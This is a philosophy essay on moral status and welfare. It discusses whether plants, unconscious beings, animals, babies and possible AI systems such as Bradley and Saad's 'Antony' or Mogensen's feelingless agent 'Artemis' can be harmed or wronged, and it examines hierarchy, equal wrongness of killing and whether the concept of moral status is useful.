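A more promising distinction is that organisms maintain themselves and saws do not. Korsgaard mentions this difference but also notes that people are getting better at building machines that maintain themselves. A robotic lawnmower already does so to a small extent when it returns to its dock with a low battery, and a future one might clean its blades and order spare parts. Few people think that a mower would start to matter for its own sake at some point during these improvements.

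Someone who thinks plants count morally could accept Basl's comparison and conclude that saws count too, if only a little. This is consistent, but it gives up the idea that made the view appealing, which is that living things are special.

Natural selection is also a doubtful guide to what is good for an individual. A male redback spider often somersaults into the female's jaws while they mate, and males that get eaten tend to father more of her young. If whatever selection favored is good for a spider, then getting eaten is good for him. That is a strange claim about his welfare, though not about his function. So the account that best explains a plant's interests may not be an account of welfare.

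### Two ways to leave out the oak

Someone who thinks an oak is not a moral patient can say that it has no welfare. On this *no-welfare view*, water helps the oak function, but nothing is good or bad for it in the sense in which things are good or bad for us. Feinberg, Simmons and Mogensen all support some version of this view. Similarly, Nye and Yoldas allow in *Artificial Moral Patients* that things can be good or bad for bacteria and cars "in some sense", but deny that these are benefits and harms of the kind that create duties.

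One could instead grant that the oak has a welfare but say that only the welfare of conscious beings counts. We can call this the *consciousness condition*. Mogensen cites Basl as someone who holds it. The philosopher Andrew Lee has proposed an intermediate view, on which an unconscious being can have goods such as knowledge, but only conscious beings are welfare subjects.

Even if only conscious beings' welfare counts, consciousness need not itself be the reason to help them. A promise gives you a reason to keep it only if nobody forced you to make it, but your reason is that you promised. Similarly, the reason to help a conscious being may be that its life is going badly, and this may be a reason only if the being is conscious.

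Both views exclude the oak, but they can differ on a being that has experiences and goals without ever feeling pleasure, pain or any emotion. If having goals is enough for a welfare, this being has one, and it also meets the consciousness condition. On Mogensen's version of the no-welfare view, nothing can be good or bad for it, though he thinks it may still have a claim to our respect.

Defenders of the no-welfare view must explain why "water is good for the oak" is not a statement about welfare, while those who accept the consciousness condition must explain why a real loss of welfare sometimes does not count morally.

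### Is the consciousness condition a prejudice?

Goodpaster thought that limiting moral consideration to sentient beings was arbitrary, and Gwen Bradford raised a similar worry in *Consciousness and Welfare Subjectivity* (2022). Mogensen, who cites both, says that the consciousness condition resembles a kind of prejudice against the unconscious. Under this condition, we count a setback when it happens to conscious beings like us but not when the same setback happens to unconscious ones, much as racists and sexists count the same harm differently depending on who suffers it.

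In a 2022 paper, Lee replied that the comparison fails because no unconscious thing plainly has interests. We can show people that they are ignoring an animal's interests by pointing to a clear case, such as a pig's pain, which is plainly bad for the pig, but we have no comparable case for unconscious things. Feinberg made a related point in *The Rights of Animals and Future Generations* when he said that rocks lack rights because the idea of rights does not apply to them, not because they are inferior.

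Lee's reply works well for someone who doubts that unconscious things have a welfare, but not for someone who accepts that they do. On the consciousness condition, the oak's life goes worse in a drought, and Lee doesn't explain in the reply why this should count for nothing.

If unconscious beings' losses don't count, the reason can't simply be that they don't feel them, since we don't always feel ours either. Suppose a woman treasures her late brother's letters, which a flood destroys while she is abroad, and she dies without hearing about it. If it is good for her to get what she wants, the flood was bad for her. The same flood destroys an archive that an unfeeling robot had the goal of preserving, and its owner switches the robot off before it finds out. If having a goal is enough for a welfare, the flood was bad for the robot too. Neither of them felt the loss, so feeling it can't be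 what makes the woman's loss count. It would also be strange if her loss counted only because she had experiences of unrelated things.

Another of Mogensen's examples suggests that consciousness as such is the wrong condition. He imagines a simple sea creature that stays in one place and filters its food from the water, and whose whole mental life is one low, muffled, unchanging tone. He doubts that it matters more, or at least much more, than an unconscious creature growing beside it. If both creatures are starving, and starvation is bad for both in the way that drought is bad for an oak, the consciousness condition counts only the first creature's starvation. The charge of prejudice seems fair here, because the tone has nothing to do with food and would sound the same if the creature were thriving.

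A better explanation of why the woman's loss counts is that she cared about the letters. She would have grieved if she had known of the loss, and she would have been glad to hear that they were safe. The robot had no comparable attachment to its archive. This explains why her other experiences and the muffled tone are irrelevant. But it is also a reason to think that the loss was never bad for the robot, at least if the resonance constraint is right. Someone who gives this explanation has moved from the consciousness condition to the no-welfare view, and no longer has to explain why a real loss of welfare doesn't count.

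So the charge of prejudice is strong against a bare consciousness condition but much weaker against the view that a being without feelings has no welfare. The remaining disagreement is about the resonance constraint. A philosopher who thinks that knowledge is good for people even if it doesn't appeal to them can't use the constraint to exclude a robot that knows things. She would need to find another difference between the robot and the people, or accept that the robot's welfare counts.

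### Artificial systems

The same disputes now appear in papers about AI. Nye and Yoldas argue that an entity is a moral patient only if it has mental states such as experiences, motivations and beliefs, because every plausible theory of welfare requires at least one of these. On a desire-fulfilment theory, then, a machine might not need consciousness, but it would need real motivations, not just behavior that we describe in terms of motivations.

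Nye and Yoldas set a demanding standard for real motivations. We add nothing to the ordinary explanation of how a thermostat works by saying that it "wants" the room to be warm. Saying that a chess program "wants" to win does help us predict its moves, but Nye and Yoldas think its states are about winning only because we built it to play chess. A person's beliefs and goals combine much more freely. If Mary believes there is a desk in her room and wants only one, she will turn down a friend's offer of another, but the same belief would lead her to act quite differently if she had other goals.

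Nye and Yoldas concluded that the AI systems of their day were very unlikely to be moral patients. They thought we should avoid building AI systems that are moral patients for now, because we already fail to look after the moral patients we have. The chess example is less helpful with newer, general-purpose systems, which can use what they learned about desks to write a story, plan an office or choose a lamp. This flexibility may be evidence of real goals, but on the no-welfare view it isn't evidence that anything is good for the system.

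In *AI Wellbeing* (2025), Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argue that some AI agents already have a welfare because they have beliefs and desires, and that they may have one even if they aren't conscious. Mogensen would deny that desires without feelings are enough. He also notes that several theories tie emotion to the body's sense of its own condition, so AI systems without bodies might reason, plan and even have experiences without being capable of happiness or suffering.

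In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (October 2025), Bradley and Saad try to avoid choosing between these positions. They argue that if an AI system is a moral patient, the usual methods of alignment (giving AI systems goals that fit human values) could wrong it in at least ten ways, including by deceiving, confining or destroying it. They imagine a system called Antony, first switched on in 2030, which matches or exceeds human abilities at almost every intellectual task, senses its surroundings and keeps learning from experience.

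Antony may be conscious. Bradley and Saad cite a 2020 survey in which about half of the philosophers of mind accepted or leaned towards accepting that future AI systems will be conscious, while 22 percent rejected the idea or leaned against it. They also argue that Antony might be a moral patient even if he isn't conscious, because he has desires, is an agent or has capacities that he could perfect. They argue that we can't rule these views out and that together they add to the case for taking Antony into account, though they don't claim that any of them is probable. They think we owe a being some moral consideration if there is a non-negligible chance that it is a moral patient.

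This is a sensible way to act when the theories disagree, but what caution requires depends on which theory we are guarding against. Suppose Antony has no feelings or experiences. If perfectionism is true and applies to machines, preventing him from developing his abilities may be bad for him. If the desire-fulfilment theory is true, he may lose more when someone blocks his goals, and it is unclear whether giving him new goals that he can easily achieve would harm or help him. If hedonism is true, nothing we do to him is bad for him. Someone who wants to be cautious therefore can't just treat Antony as if he were a human who might be in pain.

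This kind of caution is also hard to limit to AI. Goodpaster's view has some chance of being correct, so if a non-negligible chance of being a moral patient is enough to warrant caution, the oak may qualify, and Basl's comparison might then extend the caution to the saw. Bradley and Saad could reply that Antony is much more likely to be a moral patient and would have far more to lose. The first claim is plausible because Antony would also have many of the features that scientists associate with consciousness. The second is plausible if he is conscious. If he isn't, it depends on how much an unfeeling being can lose, which is not obvious from the theories on which he has a welfare.

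## Does a greater harm always give a stronger reason?

We have a stronger reason not to break a woman's arm than not to scrape her knee, because a broken arm is worse for her. Perhaps the strength of any reason to act for an entity's sake depends only on how much better or worse off the entity would be. On this *welfare-only view*, an equal loss gives an equally strong reason whether it happens to a person, a cat or a crab, as long as the victim is a moral patient. Many people think that some moral patients count for more than others, so that a person's loss matters more than a cat's even when the losses are equal.

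### Babies, cats and embryos

Harman arrives at the welfare-only view by trying to solve a puzzle about two common beliefs:

- Cats and human babies both have moral status, but harms to babies matter more than similar harms to cats. A baby's death matters more than a cat's, and dripping shampoo into a baby's eyes to test it is worse than dripping it into a cat's.
- A human embryo that dies in its first week, as some embryos do because of contraception, has no moral status.

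Believing that a baby's death matters more than a cat's can seem inconsistent with believing that an embryo has no moral status. If the baby's death matters more, the obvious explanation is that babies have more moral status. But cats perceive the world, move around, feel pain and form attachments at least as well as newborn babies do. The baby, unlike the cat, has the potential to become an adult person, so this potential must be what raises its status. An embryo has the same potential, so it should have some moral status too.

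One could answer that potential raises a being's status only if the being already has some status for another reason, such as feeling pain. This would exclude the embryo, but it doesn't explain why potential should work that way. Harman thinks the argument goes wrong earlier, when it moves from "a baby's death matters more" to "a baby has more moral status". That step assumes that the two deaths are equally bad for those who die. Both lose future happiness, but the baby also loses the chance to live as an adult, so death is worse for the baby. This is enough to explain why its death matters more. Similarly, pain may be worse for a baby because the psychological effects may last into adulthood.

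The same explanation covers adults. A woman who dies suddenly in her prime leaves her plans unfinished, and her life takes a shape she never wanted. She also has no chance to come to terms with dying or say goodbye. A cat that dies in its prime suffers none of these losses. Harman credits Peter Singer with the point that similar harms to people and animals need not be equal harms, though she doubts he would accept how she applies it to babies.

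Harman concludes that moral status has no degrees. Among beings that have it, one harm matters more than another if and only if it is worse for its victim. She uses made-up numbers to show how this differs from the view that moral status has degrees, multiplying the badness of death for each being by its moral status.

| Being | Strength of the reason not to kill it | If babies have more status than cats | If status has no degrees |
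|---|---|---|---|
| Baby | 10 | Harm 5 × status 2 | Harm 10 × status 1 |
| Cat | 5 | Harm 5 × status 1 | Harm 5 × status 1 |
| Embryo that dies in its first week | 0 | Harm 5 × status 0 | Harm 10 × status 0 |

The reasons are equally strong whether potential raises the baby's moral status or only makes its death more harmful. But if potential raises the baby's status from 1 to 2, it should also raise the embryo's above 0, which conflicts with Harman's view that a being that is never conscious has no moral status. If potential only makes death more harmful, there is no conflict. The embryo loses as much as the baby does, but its loss doesn't matter because it has no moral status.

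This solution supports only the claim that *many* harms to babies matter more than similar harms to cats. Harman's example of an exception is the loss of a mother cat's milk, which is serious for a newborn kitten but hardly matters to a baby. Few people will mind this exception, but babies with a fatal illness are a harder case.

Suppose a baby is certain to die within a week. Killing it now doesn't seem to deprive it of an adult life, yet most people still think its death would matter more than a healthy cat's. Harman replies that such babies do have a very low chance of growing up, and that we can harm them by lowering it further. She adds that they are already badly off, which on some views makes a loss worse for them. Neither reply helps much if the chance is negligible. The baby then loses about a week, while the cat may lose ten years, so being badly off would have to make the baby's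 week matter more than the cat's ten years. The welfare-only view seems to imply that we have a stronger reason to spare the cat.

Philosophers also disagree about how bad death is for a healthy baby. On McMahan's view in *Suffering and Moral Status* (2021), the strength of a being's interest in staying alive depends on how much good its future holds and how closely its present mind is connected to its future mind. A newborn has no plans for adulthood and will remember nothing of its first weeks. If these connections matter, the baby's interest in its distant future is weaker than the amount of good in that future suggests, and Harman's explanation of why its death matters more than a cat's is less secure.

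### How could one being count for more than another?

Kagan, in *For Hierarchy in Animal Ethics*, calls the view that all moral patients have the same status "unitarianism", and defends a hierarchy instead. His main argument is that the features that give a being moral status, such as its psychological capacities, come in degrees, so unless something prevents it, a being with more of them should count for more. People have these features to a greater degree than dogs, and dogs to a greater degree than fish, so people count for more than dogs, and dogs for more than fish.

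A unitarian can reject the second step. More developed capacities give a being more ways to gain and lose, so they already affect how strong our reasons are. We need a further argument for counting those capacities again when we decide how much each gain or loss matters. Kagan believes our judgments about particular cases give plenty of support for counting them again, but those judgments support it only if the losses being compared really are equal.

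Philosophers have also meant different things by counting for more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several possibilities:

- The same kinds of reason apply to all moral patients but differ in strength. There might be a very strong reason not to kill a person, a fairly strong one not to kill a dog and a weak one not to kill a fish.
- We may not kill a person even when doing so would produce the most good overall, but we may treat a lesser being in whatever way produces the most good, with its own good included.
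- Fewer kinds of reason apply to lesser beings. Perhaps we have a reason not to interfere with them but none to help them or to treat them fairly.
- Lesser beings have protection against fewer kinds of interference. For example, there might be a reason not to hurt a chicken but none not to kill it.

Only the first of these resembles weighting each being's welfare differently. As McMahan describes Kagan's version, a being's welfare is multiplied by its status. If an animal has half the status of a person, suffering that is bad for the animal to degree 10 makes the world worse by only 5. McMahan would rather not discount anyone's suffering below its actual badness, so he suggests a scale that starts at 1 and gives people a higher number, such as 2. He notes that Kagan could do the same. The choice doesn't affect comparisons between the two beings, since a person's suffering counts twice as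 much as the same suffering in the animal on either scale.

McMahan's best example in favor of such a multiplier is a creature that feels pleasure and pain but has no memories, desires, hopes or fears, and nothing else that connects its mind at one moment with its mind at another. There is a reason to stop its pain for its own sake, but McMahan thinks the creature is little more than the place where the pain occurs. He finds it hard to believe that a person's pain matters no more than an equal pain in this creature. Suppose the creature's pain has a badness of 100 and a person's pain has a badness of 90, and you can relieve only one of them. With a multiplier of 2 for the person, the reason to help the creature has a strength of 100 and the reason to help the person has a strength of 180, so you should help the person even though the creature's pain is worse.

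An example from his own life pulls McMahan the other way. He once had kidney stones so painful that they drove out nearly all thought, and a dog could presumably have a very similar experience. If a stranger who could relieve only one of them tossed a coin and the dog won, McMahan would feel he had some complaint. He could say that the stranger owed some partiality to a fellow person, or that the pain was keeping him from more than it was keeping the dog from. But he doubts he could honestly complain that the stranger had ignored his higher status. He leans towards thinking that an animal's suffering matters less than equal suffering in a person, but he can't believe it matters much less.

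Both examples are easy to misjudge because equal pain is hard to imagine in such different minds. We may assume that the creature without memories feels less than we do, or count the dread that a person would feel along with the pain. McMahan himself warns that suffering can be worse for a person because it stops her from doing other things, affects the rest of her life, or comes with an understanding of what it means. A unitarian can accept all these points, since each concerns how bad the suffering is for its victim.

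### The trouble with small differences

If greater capacities give a being higher status, people with greater capacities should have higher status than other people. Kagan calls this the problem of normal variation. Such differences in status would not greatly trouble him, since they would be tiny compared with the difference between a person and a fly, and we could ignore them in practice. But he knows that many people will want a better answer.

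A common answer is that moral status depends on reaching a threshold. On one such view, anyone who can value things has full moral status, however well or badly she does it. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* describes the standard objection that it seems arbitrary to give a status to a being with just enough of some capacity and deny it to a being with slightly less. The alternative is what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a scalar conception, on which status comes in degrees, without sudden jumps. But if status depended on intelligence, this conception would give cleverer people a stronger right not to be killed.

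Kagan avoids the problem by asking which moral rules would suit agents with our actual abilities. We are bad at judging exactly how sophisticated a given mind is, so we would make many mistakes if we used a system with many levels of status. He guesses that the best system would have about half a dozen levels, put all ordinary adults on the same one, and normally assign animals to levels by species. But if a golden retriever took a miraculous vitamin and began to write poetry and discuss its plans for next summer, we should give it the same status as a person.

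This gives people equal status, but for an odd reason. Kagan accepts that there could be more levels if we were better at telling minds apart, though he doubts that ordinary adults would ever need more than one. If someone invented a cheap and completely reliable test of psychological capacities, the practical case for putting all adults on one level would weaken. But people who believe in human equality don't usually think it depends on the lack of such a test.

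The choice between unitarianism and hierarchy may also matter less in practice than it seems. Allegri (2021), in *Unitarianism or Hierarchical Approach for Moral Status?*, plays down the opposition between them, and Kagan agrees with unitarians that our present treatment of animals is a moral horror. If a hen's pain counted only a tenth as much as a person's, the pain of a thousand hens would still count as much as the same pain in a hundred people.

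### Killing people who have different amounts to lose

The welfare-only view is harder to defend for killing than for pain. Suppose one murderer kills a woman who would otherwise have had 60 more good years, and another kills a man who would have had 5. If each year is equally good and the reason not to kill is proportional to the loss, the reason not to kill the woman was twelve times as strong. But most people think the two murders were equally wrong.

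McMahan defends this common judgment, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the "equal wrongness thesis". According to the thesis, when a person is wrongfully killed, the victim's age, intelligence, temperament and social circumstances make no difference to how wrong the killing is, but other things can, such as the number of victims or whether the victim was the killer's own child. The thesis doesn't extend to saving lives. A doctor with one dose of a drug may well have a stronger reason to give it to the woman than to the man, because the woman has more to lose.

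People are quite willing to let the size of a harm affect how wrong an act is when the harm is less serious than death. As McMahan points out, it is much worse to make someone suffer intensely for twenty hours than for ten seconds. Killing seems to be an exception. McMahan concludes in *Death, Killing, and War* that the badness of death for the victim can't adequately explain why killing is wrong.

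The two murders may be equally wrong because the victims have equal status, but status can't make them equally wrong by multiplying welfare.

| How we work out the strength of the reason | Victim with 60 years left | Victim with 5 years left | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years lost | 60 | 5 | 12 to 1 |
| Years lost × 100 for a person's status | 6,000 | 500 | 12 to 1 |
| Years lost + a fixed amount of 1,000 | 1,060 | 1,005 | About 1.05 to 1 |

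Multiplying both losses by the same number doesn't change their ratio. To make the two reasons close in strength, we have to add something large that doesn't depend on how long the victim had left to live. So the equal wrongness thesis is a problem for Kagan's kind of hierarchy as well as for Harman's principle, unless we add a further reason.

Another of McMahan's cases supports this conclusion. A 20-year-old will die within hours unless she receives an organ. Surgeons could take one from a young pig that would otherwise live another ten years, or secretly kill a dying patient for his. The patient has a few days left, no family or friends, and nothing he still hopes to finish. He has refused to be killed, and his organ is slightly more likely to work. McMahan thinks the surgeons ought to kill the pig, although the pig would lose more by dying.

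If the patient has three days left, the pig loses about 1,200 times as many days as he does. Even if one of his days is worth ten of the pig's, his welfare would have to count more than 120 times as much as the pig's to make killing him worse. But the kidney stone case suggested that an animal's pain counts nearly as much as a person's, so no single multiplier fits both cases. There is more likely a reason not to kill the patient that has little to do with how much he would lose. The usual candidate is respect for his authority over his own life.

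### Can the welfare-only view explain equal wrongness?

Someone who holds the welfare-only view could try to count the fixed amount as a harm. Harman counts unwanted medical treatment as bad for the patient, and being killed against your will might similarly be very bad for you, apart from the years you lose.

For the reasons in the two murders to be within 10 percent of each other in strength, the harm would have to be as bad for each victim as losing about 545 good years. In that case, it would be far better for you to die of an illness at twenty than to live happily until a murderer killed you at eighty, yet almost nobody would choose the illness. Murder may well be worse for its victim than a natural death at the same moment, but not by nearly that much.

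Another response is that we confuse how wrong a murder is with how the law should treat it. Courts need a simple rule, and it would be intolerable if murderers could get shorter sentences by proving that their victims had weak hearts. This explains why the law should ignore life expectancy, but people also ignore it when they judge how wrong a murder is outside court. They say a young woman's death is a greater tragedy than an old man's, but they don't think the old man's killer did something less wrong.

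The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen argues that the equal wrongness thesis conflicts with two other plausible claims. One is that making someone unconscious is more seriously wrong the longer the unconsciousness lasts. The other is that making someone unconscious for the rest of their life is as wrong as killing them. Suppose one poisoner puts the woman to sleep for her remaining 60 years, and another puts the man to sleep for his remaining 5. If poisoning her is worse than poisoning him, and each poisoning is as wrong as killing the same person, then killing her is worse than killing him. Lippert-Rasmussen thinks we should give up equal wrongness because it is the least defensible of the three.

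A defender could say that duration matters only if the victim will wake up, and that ending someone's conscious life for good is a different kind of wrong. But suppose both victims wake for the last hour of their lives. Neither poisoning is then permanent, so on this view poisoning the woman should be much worse than poisoning the man. Yet if the poison had lasted one hour longer, the two poisonings would have been equally wrong, and it is hard to believe that an hour could make so much difference.

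Lippert-Rasmussen suggests that a prioritarian view can keep what is attractive about equal wrongness. On this view, a loss matters more if the person who suffers it is badly off. Victims who are chronically ill or unhappy may lose less by dying than other people do, but their losses have extra weight, so killing them need not be less wrong. But if the man who has 5 years left is 85 and has had a long and happy life, he is better off than most people, so the prioritarian view seems to make killing him even less serious.

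Others think the killings don't seem equally wrong in extreme cases. If a man has fallen from a skyscraper and will hit the ground in a second, shooting him may not seem as bad as shooting a healthy child. But a man with half an hour left might be spending it with his daughter, and killing him seems terrible, even though he would lose about a millionth of what the woman with 60 years left would lose. In 2006, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held that human life has the same constitutional protection however long it will last.

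These replies make it doubtful that all murders of persons are *exactly* equally wrong. But the welfare-only view needs more than that, because a ratio of twelve to one, let alone a million to one, is far from what most people believe. Its defenders can say that common opinion is mistaken. A utilitarian who already thinks that killing is no worse in itself than failing to save might be content with that reply, but anyone else would find it hard to accept.

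### Should we stop talking about moral status?

Some philosophers think the phrase "moral status" causes much of the trouble. *The Status of Moral Status* (Sachs 2011) recommends giving it up because it conveys nothing that we can't convey more clearly in other words. If "dogs have moral status" just means that there are reasons to treat dogs in certain ways, we could list those reasons. If it is supposed to report some further fact about dogs, we need to know what that fact adds, since a dog's pain already explains why we shouldn't kick it. Sachs also considers whether people use the phrase to express an attitude, and thinks we could do this more clearly without it too.

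Horta (2017), in *Why the Concept of Moral Status Should be Abandoned*, objects to the phrase "moral status" on each of its common meanings. If it means having an interest in living or a capacity for well-being, it is an arbitrary criterion for deciding how to treat someone. If it means that one's interests count equally with everyone else's, it only adds confusion. If it means that some beings' interests count for more than the equal interests of others, it has consequences that are hard to accept.

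Horta argues that if people's interests count for more because sophisticated thought is so valuable, then using our minds should take priority over our own well-being. On this view, a mathematician with a migraine, for example, ought to keep proving theorems instead of taking a pill and sleeping. This is a good objection to basing status on the value of thought, but Kagan could say that a capacity makes its owner count for more even if using it isn't more valuable than anything else.

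Horta also warns of "status monsters", beings with such extraordinary capacities that their interests would outweigh everyone else's combined. Kagan accepts that there could be beings with a higher status than ours and finds this humbling but not unacceptable. Dropping status wouldn't remove the difficulty, because on the welfare-only view, a being that gained vastly more happiness than we do from everything it consumed could have a similar claim on our resources.

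David DeGrazia defends the phrase "moral status" as a convenient shorthand, especially for general statements about interests and obligations. *Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status* mentions that the phrase can also be used to connect the moral claims a being has on us with its non-moral properties, such as its capacities. Someone who asks what gives infants their moral status is looking for one explanation of many different obligations, and she might miss it if she considered those obligations one at a time.

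There may also be no single explanation. A baby's capacity for pain explains why we shouldn't hurt it, but something else may explain why we shouldn't kill it. Persson (2019) treats moral significance as more basic than status and recommends doing without status, which would let us say that different features are significant for different reasons. Using "status" as shorthand does little harm if we remember this, but it helped create Harman's puzzle, which depends on inferring that babies have a higher status from our having a stronger reason not to harm them.

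We can state the disagreement about killing without using the phrase "moral status". We can ask whether the reason not to kill someone shrinks in proportion to the years they have left, and McMahan can answer that it doesn't.

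## Can a being that cannot be harmed still be wronged?

Murdering someone with five years left may be as wrong as murdering someone with sixty because both victims had authority over their own lives. But both also had a welfare, so we can't learn from this comparison whether a being needs a welfare to have that authority. If it doesn't, there could be moral patients that we can wrong but can't benefit or harm.

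In a 1984 paper, Warren Quinn distinguished between a *morality of humanity* and a *morality of respect*. Mogensen explains that "humanity" here means being humane, so the morality of humanity is about promoting welfare, including that of other animals. The morality of respect limits what we may do to rational agents, because they have the authority to direct their own lives, even unwisely. An ordinary adult comes under both, while a dog plausibly comes only under the morality of humanity. Mogensen asks whether there could be a being that we must respect even though nothing is good or bad for it.

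### The housemate's stew

Suppose your housemate is a vegan and you think her diet is bad for her. You secretly add meat to her lentil stew, in amounts too small for her to taste. Her health improves and she never finds out. Most people would say that you have wronged her, even though she is better off. Mogensen, who gives this example, thinks you wrong her whether she avoids meat for her health or because she believes eating it is wrong, and even if you did it so that she would have the strength to look after her sick mother.

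Her complaint against you is that you made a decision that was hers to make. Someone who thinks that only welfare matters could reply that the meat was bad for her after all, because she didn't want to eat any. But if it had got into the stew through an honest mistake at the factory, she would have eaten just as much of it against her wishes, yet she would not have the same complaint against anyone.

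Some objections to how a person is treated have little to do with her welfare. Suppose a woman gives $50 to a charity that builds libraries, and you secretly redirect the money to one that prevents blindness. She is $50 poorer either way, she will never learn where the money went, and it does more good where you sent it. She could still object that the choice of charity was hers, though it would be hard to argue that you made her life worse.

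### Artemis

Mogensen's argument requires a clearly autonomous agent, one who governs her own thoughts and actions. He describes one called Artemis, who might be an alien or a robot. She thinks about what to do instead of following her impulses. She judges what is good or right and acts on those judgments, which are coherent and reasonably accurate. She also knows enough about the world to understand her options and their likely consequences. Nobody has brainwashed her or planted values in her that she can't get rid of.

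Many philosophers think that emotions help people to govern themselves, and someone who acts out of love against her better judgment may be autonomous too. Mogensen can accept this, because he doesn't claim that every autonomous agent is like Artemis. He claims only that a being who meets all these conditions is autonomous. His argument runs as follows:

1. Things can be good or bad for a being only if it is capable of feelings, such as emotions, moods, pleasures and pains.
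2. A being could meet all the conditions that make Artemis autonomous without being capable of feelings.
3. So a being could be autonomous without having a welfare.
4. Some of our reasons to respect people's choices do not depend on what is good for those people.
5. So we could wrong an autonomous being by interfering with her even if nothing was good or bad for her.

Mogensen supports the first premise by pointing out that most theories of welfare involve feelings, and that something can hardly be good for you if you feel nothing at all about it. Utilitarians will object to the fourth premise because they think all our reasons come from welfare. Mogensen does not try to refute their view. He addresses people who already agree that putting meat in the stew is wrong for reasons beyond the housemate's welfare, and he asks why those reasons should protect only beings that have a welfare.

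### Can anyone act for reasons without feelings?

Many philosophers follow David Hume in thinking that beliefs alone never lead anyone to act. I believe there is water in the tap, but I won't turn it on unless I also want water. If wanting something involves feelings, a being without feelings wants nothing and so has no reason to do anything. The second premise would then be false.

Mogensen replies that the leading modern followers of Hume either don't define desires in terms of feelings or are talking only about human psychology. But this reply raises another problem, because Quinn's man who turns on radios has a desire without feelings, and it doesn't make sense of his behavior. Quinn thought the man lacks the thought that something good will come of turning on radios. The philosopher Declan Smithies thinks he lacks feelings of desire. Mogensen believes that either would be enough to make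 sense of his behavior, and Artemis can have the thought without the feelings.

Smithies argues that believing something is good isn't enough, because the belief has to be justified and can only pass on the justification it already has. Mogensen responds that we can require the belief to be justified, and that Smithies hasn't shown that only feelings could justify it. A color-blind man can know that a traffic light is red from its position or from a friend. Similarly, Artemis could learn from others that pain is bad and decide to spend her life curing diseases. It is harder to see how she could discover that anything was worthwhile in a universe where nobody had ever felt anything, but the argument doesn't depend on her living in one.

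Another objection is that Artemis must have emotions whenever she judges that something is good or bad, because emotions are judgments of value. Robert Solomon and Martha Nussbaum have defended versions of the view that emotions are judgments of value, but on their accounts only some of these judgments are emotions. They must be about particular subjects, such as important things beyond one's control, and one must make them in a particular way, for example hastily and dogmatically. If a flood threatens her laboratory, Artemis can judge calmly that this is bad and start moving the equipment.

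A third group of philosophers, the non-cognitivists, deny that value judgments describe the world as ordinary beliefs do. Artemis couldn't make such judgments if they were feelings, but Allan Gibbard's version of non-cognitivism doesn't require feelings. For Gibbard, to judge that an action is rational is to accept a norm that permits it. Accepting a norm means roughly that you tend to follow it and would sincerely defend it in discussion, both of which Artemis could do.

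### Might things be good for Artemis after all?

Critics can more easily dispute the first premise. If pursuing goals is enough to give a being a welfare, Artemis is better off when her projects succeed, and we can explain why killing her is wrong by what she would lose. Mogensen thinks that such theories are mistaken, and that perfectionism need not apply to her if she is a robot.

The most difficult case for Mogensen is autonomy itself, which Artemis has by definition and which some philosophers consider a part of welfare. He points out that they use the word in different senses. For Steven Wall, autonomous people neither drift through life nor adopt all their projects from others. Artemis might not be autonomous in this sense, since she could decide, after careful thought, to let others choose her projects. But Mogensen admits that other philosophers, such as Brad Hooker and Jonathan Pugh,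 mean the power of self-government that he gives to Artemis. If they are right that this power is good for whoever has it, there can't be an autonomous being without a welfare.

Even if autonomy is part of welfare, its value wouldn't explain why we should respect someone's choices. The man who refuses an operation would have ten more years of autonomy if his doctors sedated him and operated anyway. If our reason for respecting his choice were to give him more autonomy, it would favor operating. The reason against operating is that the decision is his. The same would be true of Artemis. A critic who shows that things can be good for her has shown that she isn't an example of a moral patient without a welfare, but we might still have reasons to respect her that don't come from her welfare.

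### Do only beings with interests matter?

In *Moral Status*, David DeGrazia and Joseph Millum hold that only beings with interests can be moral patients. They agree with Mogensen that a being without feelings has no welfare, because they think nobody can want or care about anything without a capacity for pleasant or unpleasant experiences. But they draw the opposite conclusion, that a being like Artemis would have no moral status.

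DeGrazia and Millum can explain the housemate's complaint without accepting Mogensen's fourth premise. Their examples of a person's interests include living by her values, so whoever puts meat in the housemate's stew sets back one of her interests even if her health improves. This explains the complaint better than considering only her health, but it makes Artemis harder to exclude, since Artemis also has values and lives by them. DeGrazia and Millum would have to say that living by her values is not in Artemis's interest because she can't care about them in the sense that involves feelings.

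The housemate's feelings about meat may not be so important. Suppose she became a vegan because of a philosophical argument, takes no pleasure in it, and would merely be annoyed at her own carelessness if she ate meat by accident. It still seems wrong to tamper with her food. If our reason not to do so doesn't depend on how strongly she feels about this principle, we need an explanation of why that reason would disappear if she had no feelings about anything.

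DeGrazia and Millum also treat as an axiom that all persons have moral status. By a person, they mean someone who understands herself as existing over time and as having something like a life story. She can make plans and remember her past. They don't mention pleasure or pain in this definition. If Artemis remembers building her laboratory and is planning next year's experiments, she seems to be a person, so she would have moral status under the axiom but not under the interest requirement. DeGrazia and Millum could reply that nobody can have a life story unless things go well or badly for her. Otherwise, they would have to limit the axiom to persons who can feel.

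### Respect for people's own idea of a good life

Someone might accept that respecting people is different from promoting their welfare, but think that respect makes sense only for people who have a welfare. Pugh holds that autonomous choices must rest partly on the agent's beliefs about what a good life is. This suggests that when we respect people's autonomy, we respect their ability to live by their own views of what is best *for them*. If nothing is good or bad for Artemis and she knows it, she has no such views for us to respect. On this account, the fourth premise is true only of people who have a welfare, so it doesn't support the conclusion.

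Mogensen answers that we also have reason to respect choices people make on moral grounds. A housemate who avoids meat for the sake of animals may have no opinion about whether this is good for her, but her complaint about the stew is as strong as that of a housemate who avoids meat for her health. The woman who gave money for libraries wasn't trying to improve her own life either.

A related reply, which is harder to answer, is that we may have authority over our own lives because we are the ones who have to live them. If your parents choose the wrong career for you, you are the one who has to go to work every day. This authority might then extend to choices that don't affect your welfare, much as your right to keep strangers out of your garden extends to a corner you never use. Artemis would have no such authority to begin with, because no decision could turn out badly for her.

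Mogensen could say that Artemis also has to live with the results, since someone who wrecks her laboratory may destroy her life's work. But his critic will ask why this gives her a complaint if it leaves her no worse off. Cases about housemates and hospital patients can't settle this, because everyone in them can be made better or worse off.

### Vulcans

In his 2022 book *Reality+*, David Chalmers imagines beings he calls Vulcans, after the unemotional aliens in *Star Trek*. They are conscious and may have rich experiences, as well as intellectual and moral goals, but they never feel pleasure, pain, happiness or sorrow. If only beings with such feelings were moral patients, it would be acceptable to kill any number of Vulcans to give a small benefit to someone who does have feelings. Chalmers thinks this would be monstrous. Mogensen agrees, using a version in which the benefit is a huckleberry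 for a hamster.

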